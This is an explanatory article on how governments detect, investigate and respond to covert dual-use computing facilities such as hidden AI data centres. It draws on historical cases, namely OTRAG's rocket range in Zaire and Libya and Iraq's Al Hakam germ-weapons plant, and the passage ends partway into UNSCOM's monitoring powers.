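# How governments find and respond to covert dual-use computing facilities

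## What makes a computing facility covert, and who can act against it

A dual-use computing facility is a site whose equipment can serve both civilian and military or intelligence purposes. Almost any large data centre qualifies, since the processors that rank products for a shop can also sort surveillance photographs for an army. Such a site becomes covert when someone conceals its existence, owner, use or hardware from an authority entitled to know. Governments faced this problem with rocket ranges, biological plants and nuclear facilities long before they faced it with computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it more important, because developers now train the most capable models on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in complexes that can use as much electricity as a city.

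In European Union (EU) export law, "dual-use" items are those, including software and technology, that can be used for both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's summary *Dual-use export controls*. The EU's list includes computers, nuclear materials and propulsion systems. Writers on war often use the term more narrowly, for a site that is serving both purposes at once. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from a British defence institute, uses it for data centres with both civilian and military workloads. It notes that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on the public cloud and that Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts the US military's Maven Smart System. Any data centre is dual-use under the broader EU definition, so the dispute is usually over whether anyone has put it to military use.

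### The site, the owner, the use and the hardware

Ordinary business secrecy does not make a facility covert. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 US states. In most of them, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials said the agreements barred them from informing their constituents. The officials still knew that someone planned a data centre, and where. The shell companies are closer to being covert, because the owner behind one is covert if the law entitles an official to know who it is and the official cannot find out.

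EU law illustrates the difference between a confidential facility and an undeclared one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres whose computers have an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report the owner, operator and location to a European database. The Commission and the member states keep individual entries confidential, so the state knows about sites that the public cannot look up. A site of that size would be undeclared if its operator never reported it.

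What the concealer hides may be any of four things, and an invented case of each will fix the differences:

- The site: an army fills a hall on one of its bases with AI chips and leaves it off the list of data centres that its government has agreed to declare.
- The owner: a trading company buys a data centre abroad, and the host state's registry shows the company but not the foreign defence ministry that pays for it.
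- The use: a firm tells its host that it trains weather models, while part of its cluster transcribes intercepted telephone calls for an intelligence service.
- The hardware: a well-known commercial data centre reports older, unrestricted chips, and some of its racks contain newer ones that the exporting state never licensed.

One facility can combine several of these, and what is hidden from one government may be visible to another. In a Shanghai case from November 2026, a Chinese company had offered a rack of advanced Nvidia chips as collateral for a bank loan, and documents submitted to Chinese regulators gave the rack's serial number, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Local media had described the site. US law forbids shipping those chips to China without a licence, so it was the hardware that was hidden, and only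 from the US government, since Chinese authorities had a record of it.

### What an AI data centre contains

*Data centers*, a public catalogue by the research group Epoch AI, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings near each other that run hardware specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. An Nvidia GB300 rack, the type in the Shanghai filings, holds 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors. It is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Fast links join the chips so they can work together on one model, and slower links connect the site to its users and to other sites.

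Most of what an outsider can see relates to electricity and heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation where power arrives from the grid. Each can also appear in paperwork. For instance, diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application may give their number and capacity.

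Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia H100 chip. They divide the maximum number of 8-bit operations per second that all the chips at a site could perform by the figure for one H100, about 1.98 quadrillion. To estimate power from a known number of chips, Epoch AI multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives the "IT power". It then multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others to account for cooling and electrical losses, unless it has better evidence.

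A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, or somewhat more. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the 10-megawatt figure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. That implies about 12 megawatts for 10,000. At these rates, the EU's reporting duty begins at roughly 400 to 500 H100-equivalents.

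The ratio of power to computing varies considerably with the chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in the Epoch AI catalogue, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts of IT power, or about 8.4 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for a site in Inner Mongolia with less efficient Chinese chips, or 21 megawatts per 10,000. An inspector who knew only how much electricity a facility used could misjudge its computing by a factor of two or more.

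A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents has less than one per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it would fit in about 2,000 square metres, and that a site a hundredth that size would fit in a 12-metre container. At Epoch AI's general rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the larger site's 10 megawatts would cost about $380 million, about two thirds of it for servers and networking.

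A large project also does not have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to be able to spread a training run over, say, 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, with a penalty that a determined state could accept. If they are right, a government looking for one very large building may miss such a project.

### Owning, colocating and renting

Knowing who owns a data centre building is often little help in identifying who uses the chips inside. The European Commission's regulation distinguishes three arrangements. In an enterprise data centre, one organisation runs both the building and the computers, solely for its own needs. In a colocation data centre, the operator sells space, power, cooling and security to customers who bring their own servers. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator also supplies the computers, and customers run their own software on them. Cloud rental works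 this way and gives customers remote access, which means they use chips over a network without possessing them.

The operator of an enterprise data centre also holds and uses the hardware, so an investigator who identifies the operator has found all three. In colocation, the landlord and the holder of the machines are different parties. The landlord knows who signed the lease and how much power the tenant takes, but need not know what the servers are doing. EU law allows for this gap in the landlord's knowledge. In the first two reporting periods, a colocation operator that could not gather some of the required data was permitted to state what share of its floor area the report covered. It may also collect figures from customers anonymously. Other tenants know even less than the landlord. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that landlords rarely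 advertise who else is on the floor. They estimate that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity.

A cloud company holds the chips itself and has a much better view of its customers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that such companies collect data on each client's utilisation and network traffic, and so are well aware of who rents large amounts. But their records identify the account holder, who may be acting for somebody else. A cloud company may also keep its servers in a colocation hall, where the landlord knows the cloud company but not its clients. Outsiders can learn even less. Epoch AI concedes that even after a perfect analysis of a building, its researchers sometimes do not know who uses it, because rental deals between AI developers and cloud companies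 are often secret.

### Who may act, and on what authority

The host state, where the facility is located, has the widest powers. It can require permits and reports, send inspectors, and prosecute. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns American companies that foreign governments may have legal powers to compel them to disclose data or alter operations. For the United States, Shah and Feldman point to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases, as a means of blocking foreign ownership of data centres. These powers help expose a covert facility only if the host government wants to find it. If that government is hiding the facility, its control over the territory protects the site.

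An exporting state has authority over goods. Under the EU rules, an exporter seeking a licence must tell the authorities the end-user, destination and end use, and must keep records for five years. Member states can refuse the licence, and in some circumstances can require one even for items that are not on the control list. Once the goods have arrived, the exporting state has much less authority. It can ask for an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are where the buyer declared and are being used as declared, but its officials cannot enter a building in another country without permission. Shah and Feldman raise the same problem for US regulators, who have no jurisdiction over the places where most new data centres are being built.

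An international body can act where a treaty or a United Nations Security Council resolution empowers it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is the usual model for an AI counterpart, which at the end of 2026 had only been proposed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that such a body would have to check that declared uses of AI chips are what the declaring party claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. They suggest that if a party refused to cooperate, others could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

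Every other state can use only intelligence, diplomacy and force. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as a separate layer of verification. They say a state may be able to use it without anyone's consent, but third parties find the results hard to check.

Just Security, a law and policy forum, separates two legal questions about the use of force. The first is whether a state may use force on another's territory at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits it, but Article 51 preserves self-defence. The second, under the law of armed conflict, is whether the particular building is a lawful target. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) sets out the test. The building's use or purpose must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A mere capacity for military work is not enough.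 Even when a building meets the test, the attacker must observe proportionality and take precautions.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck AWS data centres in the Gulf. Brookings counts three damaged facilities, while RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), the researcher Vincent Boulanin judged it very likely that the target was purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful, but said it is very difficult to know what military activities, if any, the centres served. Nobody had hidden these buildings, and the dispute was entirely about their use, which neither side's public evidence settled. SMEX, a Beirut-based digital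 rights organisation, cites civil society reports that US and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises two more unsettled questions: whether data can itself be a lawful target, and when a data centre's staff might lose their protection as civilians.

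### Detection, investigation and response

Detection gives a government reason to think that a site exists or differs from its description. Investigation establishes who owns the site, what it does and what it contains. Response is whatever the government then does. Each requires different powers, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. In the Shanghai case, detection came from a loan filing. Bloomberg's reporters then entered the serial number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made the rack, but Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought it. A government with jurisdiction over the company could have demanded the sales record.

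Research on AI agreements has concentrated on the earlier stages. Koopmanschap and Barten take detection as the endpoint of their analysis and leave open what response should follow. The possibilities run roughly from mild to severe:

| Response | Who can usually take it |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Anyone may ask; as a rule only the host state can compel an answer on the spot |
| Visit or inspection | The host state; the exporting state with the host's consent; an international body with a mandate |
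| Continuing monitoring, or limits on what the site may run | The host state; an international body with a mandate |
| Refusal of export licences, or a trade blacklisting | The exporting state |
| Financial or diplomatic sanctions | Any state; the Security Council |
| Disconnection from power or networks, or seizure of equipment | The host state |
| Forced sale, or closure | The host state |
| Expulsion of the operator | The host state |
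| Sabotage or armed attack | Another state, with the legal limits on force described above |

Only the host government can take most of the measures in the middle of the table. An outside government that wants a site closed must generally persuade the host to close it, use measures that work slowly from a distance, or attack the site.

### Whether anyone has found a hidden AI site of frontier scale

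As of early December 2026, no covert computing facility has been publicly confirmed. The best-known candidate is speculative. Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, argued in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing could shelter a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Webster also wrote that there was "no public evidence" of large-scale AI computing there, but that a government committed to such a programme would conceal the evidence. That may be true, but the same argument applies to any large fenced site, so it is not evidence that this one contains such a data centre.

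The lack of public reports is only moderately reassuring. Brookings describes data centres as costly to conceal, which is surely right for the largest. But Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably ordinary capacity that nobody has catalogued yet, so a site's absence from the list is almost no evidence that it is covert. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Even a site at the top of that range would have about a fifteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

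Evidence of how governments respond after finding a concealed site therefore has to come from other kinds of cases. Some involve computing (bitcoin mines, hosting companies and diverted chips), but none of these is a hidden AI site of frontier scale. Three cases outside computing give a fuller history of events, from first suspicion through inspection to expulsion, demolition or bombing: a private rocket range in Zaire, a germ-weapons plant in Iraq and an enrichment plant under an Iranian mountain.

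## A private rocket range expelled from Zaire, 1975 to 1979

OTRAG (Orbital Transport- und Raketen-Aktiengesellschaft) was a West German company that tried to build a cheap satellite launcher in the 1970s. It leased part of Shaba, a province in the south-east of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and launched three rockets there in 1977 and 1978. In April 1979 President Mobutu Sese Seko's government ordered it to stop. By then Soviet, East German and some Western critics had accused the company for almost two years of testing missiles for the West German government, but none had published evidence of a missile. OTRAG moved to Libya, where the army reportedly ran much of the operation and later seized the equipment.

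The engineer Lutz Kayser had developed the rocket's design with about 4 million marks from the West German research ministry. In 1974 the West German government committed to the European Ariane rocket and stopped funding his work, so Kayser founded OTRAG to continue with private money, according to SpaceOps News' *OTRAG* (2014), a technical history whose editor admired him. By July 1978, some 600 German investors had put in $26 million, according to *African Deception*, a long defence of the company published that month in the American magazine Reason. Kurt Debus, a former director of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, chaired the board. OTRAG could test engines on a rented stand in southern Germany, but it needed a large, nearly empty area for flights.

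### The lease

Zaire and OTRAG signed the lease on 26 March 1976, to run until 2000. Tad Szulc, a former New York Times correspondent, attacked the company in Penthouse, whose press release is in CIA's *Penthouse News Release on German Missile Range in Zaire* (1977). Robert Poole, Reason's editor, wrote a defence of it. Both describe the lease's terms in detail and quote a clause that let OTRAG "take all measures that it deems necessary" to exercise full power in the territory. The company could have residents removed, and it had disciplinary power over its own staff and their families. Zaire closed the airspace to all aircraft except its own and OTRAG's. Nobody could make observations in the area without the company's permission.

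Even the size of the area is uncertain. Poole gives 100,000 square kilometres. The Paris weekly Jeune Afrique gave 160,000 in an April 1979 article, which the US government's JPRS translated in *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa* (1979). Szulc gives 100,000 square miles, about 260,000 square kilometres, which looks like Poole's number with the wrong unit.

In return, OTRAG promised to launch an experimental reconnaissance satellite for Zaire free of charge and take 20 per cent off the price of later launches. Kayser said Mobutu wanted to "see every mouse on both sides of his frontier".

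Szulc put the rent at $50 million a year and Jeune Afrique at $37.5 million plus a share of sales. Poole put it at 5 per cent of launch revenue, or about $6 million a year if business went well. But Szulc and Poole understood that Zaire would receive nothing until OTRAG had earned money from a customer's launch. So did Afrique-Asie, a left-wing Paris magazine whose May 1979 report appears in another issue of JPRS's *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa* (1979). OTRAG never launched anything from Zaire for a customer, so Mobutu probably collected little or no rent and had little income to lose by cancelling.

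### From satellite launcher to missile

A satellite launcher and a long-range ballistic missile both lift a load above the atmosphere and accelerate it. The launcher accelerates its load to a sideways speed of nearly eight kilometres a second, fast enough to stay in orbit, while a missile's engines cut out earlier so that the warhead falls on its target. A rocket that can reach orbit is therefore powerful enough to reach a distant city, although its owner would still need accurate guidance and a warhead that can survive the heat of re-entry.

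OTRAG's design raised a further worry because it was cheap and came in standard pieces. The basic unit was a steel tube 27 centimetres across, with a simple engine at the bottom. Compressed air pushed the fuel into the engine, so there were no pumps, and car windscreen wiper motors worked the valves. OTRAG planned to lift heavier loads by strapping more tubes together. The version planned for 1981 was meant to put ten tonnes into low orbit. A government that acquired the tubes and learned to cluster them could, in principle, have built rockets of several sizes from one production line.

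Poole conceded that the larger versions would have the range and payload of a ballistic missile. In the rocket's defence, he argued that diesel oil and nitric acid could not sit in the tanks for long without a risk of explosion, so a crew would have to fill it just before launch, slowly and in view of satellites. That is a good reason for a nuclear power to reject the design, but it matters much less to a government that wants to threaten a neighbour without satellites. The Soviet Scud missile, which many such governments bought, also burned a kerosene-type fuel with nitric acid. SpaceOps News describes an automatic procedure, developed through long testing, that could fill every tube in parallel within three minutes. If the engineers were right about their own rocket, Poole's argument is much weaker.

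The rockets that flew in Zaire were much smaller. OTRAG launched the first, about ten metres tall, on 17 May 1977. Poole reports that the launch was a complete success and the rocket reached 20 kilometres, but Jeune Afrique reported that it reached 10 kilometres before it began to tumble. A second rocket flew successfully in May 1978. Mobutu and a German television crew watched the third launch in early June 1978. The rocket crashed within seconds, and Zaire's state news agency blamed a valve.

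Angola's government feared that OTRAG's rockets were aimed at its capital, Luanda, more than 1,500 kilometres west of the range. None of the rockets flown in Shaba could have reached it, since a rocket that can climb 20 kilometres could carry the same load only roughly 40 kilometres horizontally. The fear was reasonable only if it concerned what OTRAG might build later.

### What outsiders knew, and how

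Specialists knew about the project. American space newsletters wrote about OTRAG from early 1976, and the trade magazine Aviation Week ran a detailed technical article in September 1977. Jeune Afrique reported that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had known of the company's dealings since late 1975. The claim is plausible, though the magazine gave no source.

In July 1977 the Soviet Union inspected the range itself by sending two photographic satellites, Cosmos 922 and Cosmos 932, over it. This was a use of national technical means, a state's own remote sensing, which needs no consent from the country below. Bhupendra Jasani, a satellite specialist at the Stockholm peace research institute, calculated from their orbits that Cosmos 922 made four daylight passes within days of its launch and that Cosmos 932 followed the same track at a lower altitude, where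 it could take sharper pictures.

On 8 August 1977 Afrique-Asie printed the contract. Its editor said a rebel commander from Shaba had supplied the text. West German officials said East German intelligence had organised the contract's theft from a safe in Zaire's embassy in Bonn. Jeune Afrique believed the Soviet Union had leaked the details. The text was probably genuine, since Poole relied on its clauses when he defended the company.

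Pravda and sympathetic European journals then began to describe the range as a military base. East Germany charged that OTRAG allowed West Germany to evade the post-war agreements that barred it from producing long-range rockets. In December 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, received Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, in Moscow and condemned a "missile testing center in Zaire".

Szulc's version reached the American press the same month. He wrote that West Germany was secretly testing cruise missiles and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Shaba, that up to $300 million of its defence budget might be paying for the work, and that the United States knew and approved. He also wrote that the CIA had recruited scientists for it. The CIA's director sent the press release to the head of his analysts with an order to track the story down and "confirm or deny the specific allegations".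 The memorandum suggests that he had learned of the programme from the press release, but it is not conclusive, because an agency can keep secrets from its own analysts and the order also went to the head of the clandestine service.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance also wanted to know what OTRAG was doing, and on 2 May 1978 the CIA director sent him the agency's best assessment. The covering note is now public as CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978), but the declassified file doesn't include the assessment, so it doesn't show whether the agency cleared the company or suspected it. The note does suggest that the agency knew the public side of the affair rather poorly. The director attached what he called an alleged copy of the contract and told Vance that Jeune Afrique had published it, apparently confusing that magazine with Afrique-Asie.

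Later that month, rebels based in Angola invaded Shaba. *Attack 'aims to end rocket tests'* (The Press, 1978) cites a London Observer report, which gave no source, that East Germany was directing the attack and apparently wanted to stop the rocket tests. Jeune Afrique wrote that Angola had told the rebels to make OTRAG's installations a priority target. Neither publication provided documents to support its claim, and the rebels took the mining city of Kolwezi, hundreds of kilometres from the launch pad.

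### Testing the accusations

Szulc's evidence for cruise missiles was thin. The Germans had displayed a photograph of one at the 1977 Paris air show, and unnamed American specialists thought the ground beneath it looked African. Poole pointed out that nobody can tell a cruise missile from an ordinary unmanned aircraft by its shape, because its defining part, the guidance system, is inside. Even a real German cruise missile at Paris would have proved nothing about Shaba. Szulc cited the West German defence budget as evidence for the $300 million, but added that the budget did not show it.

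Photographs of the range suggested a much smaller enterprise, with one runway, housing, a control bunker and a launch pad whose hoist local carpenters had made from logs. But OTRAG released the photographs itself, and Poole was hardly neutral, since he advised a foundation that was promoting private spaceports and one of his contributing editors had corresponded with OTRAG about further launch sites. The Soviet satellites provide better evidence. Jasani, who had their orbits but not their pictures, inferred that the pictures would clearly have shown nothing resembling a military rocket. Soviet officials did have the pictures and were campaigning against the company, yet Moscow published none. States were then reluctant to reveal how well their satellites could see, which might explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the pictures did not support the campaign.

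The charge about sovereignty was closer to the truth, because Zaire had given a foreign company sweeping powers over a territory larger than many countries. Szulc took this as proof that a government stood behind OTRAG. Poole argued that Mobutu agreed to the contract because he was nearly bankrupt, had enemies on several frontiers and wanted a spy satellite. Both explanations fit the contract, but the West German government, which was alleged to be running the missile programme, later worked to have it closed, and that fits easily only with Poole's explanation.

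OTRAG ran its range mostly in the open. Zaire, which had the clearest right to know about the range, knew that it existed and who ran it, and the company hired a public relations firm and invited television crews. OTRAG was less open about its finances. Jeune Afrique traced its money through a subsidiary in Liechtenstein, and the company's lawyer denied that the subsidiary existed. The lease terms were also secret until someone leaked them.

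The main difficulty was the use of the site. Zaire had agreed to let a tenant decide who could observe a large part of its territory, so it could not easily vouch for what happened there. Other governments had no clear right to be told. By Szulc's own account, the 1954 treaty barred West Germany from making long-range missiles on German soil but did not cover production elsewhere. The project was openly advertised, but the area was closed, so the company could not easily prove its claims about the range and critics could not disprove them.

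OTRAG and Mobutu tried to open the range to outsiders. Afrique-Asie, which was hostile to both, reported that company managers suggested putting it under United Nations control. It also reported that Mobutu invited Neto to see the range and then proposed a visit by Angolan officers. Neto was not interested. His government wanted the range dismantled, and an inspection that found no missiles would have weakened its case. Inspectors could have counted the rockets on the pad, but Angola was worried about rockets that OTRAG had not yet built.

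### Who ended the lease

Mobutu closed the range in stages. After the failed launch of June 1978, he told the Germans that they could stay but not fly any more rockets, according to The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites from jungle* (2020). Jeune Afrique, which broke the news of the cancellation on 21 April 1979, dated the suspension to August 1978 and the decision to cancel to December. OTRAG's lawyer denied the cancellation on 25 April, but the next day the political bureau of Mobutu's party, meeting in his home village, announced that it had ordered the company to stop.

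The most useful testimony about the pressure on Mobutu came from a West German foreign ministry spokesman, who spoke unofficially about his own government within weeks of the event. According to the second Jeune Afrique report in JPRS, he said that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had asked the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, to intervene with Mobutu. He said the outcome was a great relief to the ministry because the affair had begun to poison relations with the countries of the East. Bonn had a motive to exaggerate, since it would have wanted Moscow to know that it had helped. But another magazine, Afrique-Asie, supports the French part of his account. It reported that Giscard had firmly advised Mobutu, on a visit to Paris, to break the contract. It also cited a story in the daily Le Matin that French intelligence had got an airline pilot to photograph the range in late 1978.

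French advice carried weight in Kinshasa. Less than a year before the cancellation, French paratroopers had gone into Kolwezi to fight the rebels.

SpaceOps News has a different explanation, that Schmidt promised Mobutu another 100 million marks in development aid. Writing 35 years later, it gives no source for the offer and draws on a German website's history of the rocket. Afrique-Asie offers only weak support, since in May 1979 it asked whether the two sides had reached a financial settlement and who could have released such sums, but did not report that a settlement existed. The offer is plausible because Zaire was desperate for money and Bonn wanted the problem resolved, but the present evidence does not establish it.

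Soviet pressure seems to have worked mainly through other governments. Szulc reported a formal protest by the Soviet ambassador in Kinshasa. Moscow could do more by making OTRAG a political problem for Bonn, and the spokesman's remark about the East suggests that it succeeded. Jeune Afrique reported that Angola, a Soviet ally, had made dismantling the range a condition of reconciliation with Zaire. Zaire also restored relations with East Germany in January 1979, shortly after the reported decision to cancel.

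The evidence for American pressure is weaker. The Week lists the Americans, the Soviets and the French among those who pressured Mobutu. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight*, a 2025 article in the journal Astropolitics, names the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany as the main sources of resistance to OTRAG. The CIA's correspondence shows that Washington was curious and perhaps worried, but not that it made any request to Mobutu. Poole suspected American officials of feeding Szulc the story to protect their near-monopoly on spy satellites, but he had no direct evidence.

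Schmidt's request to Giscard is therefore the best-supported link to the expulsion, and the campaign from the East gave Schmidt his reason to make it. Angola had demanded that Mobutu expel OTRAG and France had advised it, a rocket had failed, and he was receiving no rent. His reason to let the company stay was the promise of a satellite some years away. The accusation that West Germany was running a missile programme in Shaba was false, or at least badly exaggerated, but it did much to bring about the expulsion. West German officials were well placed to know whether it was true, and it never persuaded them. They wanted OTRAG out because other governments believed the accusation or found it useful to say they did.

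### From Shaba to the Sahara

In 1978 an OTRAG manager said in private that he would leave Zaire the next day if anyone could name another country that would take the company. Jeune Afrique reported that Iran and Brazil had refused. Brazil did so after a visit from Schmidt, but the magazine did not say whether he had brought up OTRAG. Muammar Gaddafi then invited Kayser to Libya.

CIA's *Jarmah Missile Launch Site (OTRAG), Jarmah, Libya* (1981), an analysis of satellite images, describes the new site as a fenced compound of about two square kilometres, some 700 kilometres south of Tripoli. Its launch tower stood in an orchard, unusually close to the trees, and the analysts thought this was probably for concealment or shelter from blowing sand. The tower and fuelling equipment appeared to be identical to those OTRAG had used in Zaire. To make that comparison, the analysts must also have had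 good images of the Shaba range. Yet the secret report cited Aviation Week for the company's aims and the end of its lease in Zaire.

Libya was more secretive as a host. Kayser reported about 14 launches there from March 1981, but the public was not allowed in and no outsider could verify his account. In December 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya* reported that the company had stopped work. Suspicion had grown that autumn, when American and European intelligence reports indicated that Libyan military officials were running much of the operation. OTRAG's officials denied that the rocket programme was a cover for selling military equipment to Libya, Pakistan, Iraq and others. According to SpaceOps News, the Libyan army confiscated the company's entire $50 million inventory in 1982 and continued launching rockets.

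NTI's *Libya Missile Overview* and Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* both attribute the withdrawal to pressure from the West German government. The Wisconsin Project article adds that some of the German engineers stayed behind. A declassified US Navy file on the Pentagon's archive GulfLINK (1996) mentions a Libyan-West German team called "Otrat" that was developing a missile with a 500-kilometre range in southern Libya. The similar name suggests that the team was OTRAG's, or at least originated there.

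Expulsion moved the risk to a worse host. In Shaba, a civilian company had tested rockets for a government that wanted satellites, with German television crews present. The same equipment later went to the Libyan army in the Sahara, which had spent years trying to buy missiles. Bitcoin miners and hosting companies have also moved elsewhere when one government shut them out, though few of them found a customer as dangerous as Gaddafi.

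The damage was smaller than it might have been. FAS's *Libya* records one or two rather unsuccessful tests, far fewer than Kayser counted, and NTI lists the episode among unsuccessful ventures. Libya had already bought about 80 Scud-B missiles from the Soviet Union in 1976, and nothing it got from OTRAG came close to them in military value. Zaire was not a safe place for the work either. Rebels had invaded Shaba twice in two years, and a rocket range that survived there into the 1980s might have come under the control of someone just as dangerous.

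### What Bonn could have done

Schmidt's government got another government to remove the range, which left OTRAG with its staff and designs and a strong need for a new host country. Bonn could have acted more directly at home. OTRAG made its rockets near Stuttgart and flew supplies to Zaire from Munich, so an export licence requirement would have covered every tube and engine before it left the country. Engineers are harder to control than parts, as Libya showed, but without a supply of parts they would have had much less to work with.

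The government could also have targeted OTRAG's funding earlier. SpaceOps News writes that Schmidt eventually had a German tax court look into the company's finances. The court decided that OTRAG did not intend to make a profit, which presumably cost its investors their tax relief, and the partnership that financed it collapsed. OTRAG's shareholders dissolved it in 1986. If the court had ruled in 1978, the company might not have survived to accept Gaddafi's invitation.

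A gentler course would have been to offer OTRAG a range where other governments could watch. Its managers had already suggested United Nations control in Zaire, and in 1983, under new management, OTRAG made its last launch from Kiruna in northern Sweden. Kiruna is a site for small research rockets and could not have been used for launches into orbit, but OTRAG had only small rockets. But Bonn would then have been hosting, or at least sponsoring, the project that Moscow was calling German rearmament, and it was easier to ask Giscard for a favour.

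In 1987 West Germany and six other governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common export rules for missiles and their parts. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* presents it as a direct answer to the kind of risk OTRAG had posed. The rules treat a space launcher like a missile of the same range and payload, so a company with OTRAG's plans would have needed its own government's permission to ship a complete launcher to Shaba or the Sahara.

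## The Iraqi germ-weapons plant at Al Hakam, 1991 to 1998

Al Hakam, a plant south of Baghdad, had been Iraq's main factory for biological weapons. Unlike OTRAG's range in Zaire, which critics never got an inspector onto, it was open to United Nations inspectors from September 1991. Yet for almost four years Iraq insisted that it had built the plant to make animal feed. Import figures did most to expose the plant, because they showed that Iraq had bought far more food for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone. Similar gaps later misled American and British leaders, who wrongly assumed before the 2003 war that Iraq still had the material missing from its accounts.

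### A factory for animal feed

Iraq chose the site in March 1988. By its own later account, it began producing botulinum toxin there in April 1989 and anthrax the next month. The toxin paralyses its victims, and anthrax is a bacterium whose spores can kill people who inhale them. The main machines were fermenters, stirred tanks that grow whatever microbe the operator puts in.

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq, first inspected Al Hakam that September. By then Iraq had removed any obvious sign of weapons work, according to *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), a history by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM. Iraq was using the equipment to make yeast for animal feed, or at least trying to. It called the product single-cell protein, a term for dried microbes that livestock can eat.

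UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a 2007 history, records that Iraq first described the plant's purpose in 1991 as making vaccines, enzymes and protein, added fertiliser in April 1992 and had added a bacterial pesticide by that December. The commercial case was poor. Iraq put its annual need for the protein at 200,000 tonnes or more, but the largest fermenter it had firm plans for would have made about 500. Lorries had to bring in the raw material, and the military industry authority ran the project instead of the agriculture ministry.

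The site also fitted Iraq's account poorly. Its buildings stood in three separate areas on land measuring three kilometres by six. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) noted that the animal house had fine filters on its incoming and outgoing air. Iraq said these prevented the spread of animal diseases, but they would also have suited experiments with infectious agents. No foreign supplier had visited the site, and Iraq had given a false destination on the end-user certificate for one of the fermenters.

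All this was suspicious but inconclusive, and the inspectors disagreed among themselves. According to a former UNSCOM official cited in CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, an internal inspection report from 1994 concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to produce biological weapons. The finding infuriated some of the team's inspectors.

Laboratory tests were also inconclusive. In mid-1995 UNSCOM sent samples of the pesticide to outside laboratories, which found that nearly all lacked the gene for an insect-killing protein. Most of the dried samples had particles 1 to 10 microns across, small enough to reach the lungs. UNMOVIC later suggested less sinister explanations: the bacteria might have lost the gene during production, and the particle size probably came from the clay Iraq mixed in. It still judged the pesticide to be part of the cover story, as Iraq had by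 then admitted.

### What UNSCOM was allowed to do

Few international inspectors have had powers as wide as UNSCOM's. Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the facilities that developed and made them. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. UNSCOM could inspect the declared sites and any others it named, and could destroy what it found or supervise Iraq in doing so. In August, Resolution 707 added immediate and unconditional access to records, and in October, Resolution 715 approved long-term monitoring. An oil embargo gave Iraq a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors.

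By October 1995, an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had flown 269 missions for UNSCOM, and UNSCOM's helicopter teams had flown more than 600. UNSCOM had also installed 16 cameras at Al Hakam. Its biological monitoring covered 79 sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, because so many ordinary businesses own fermenters.

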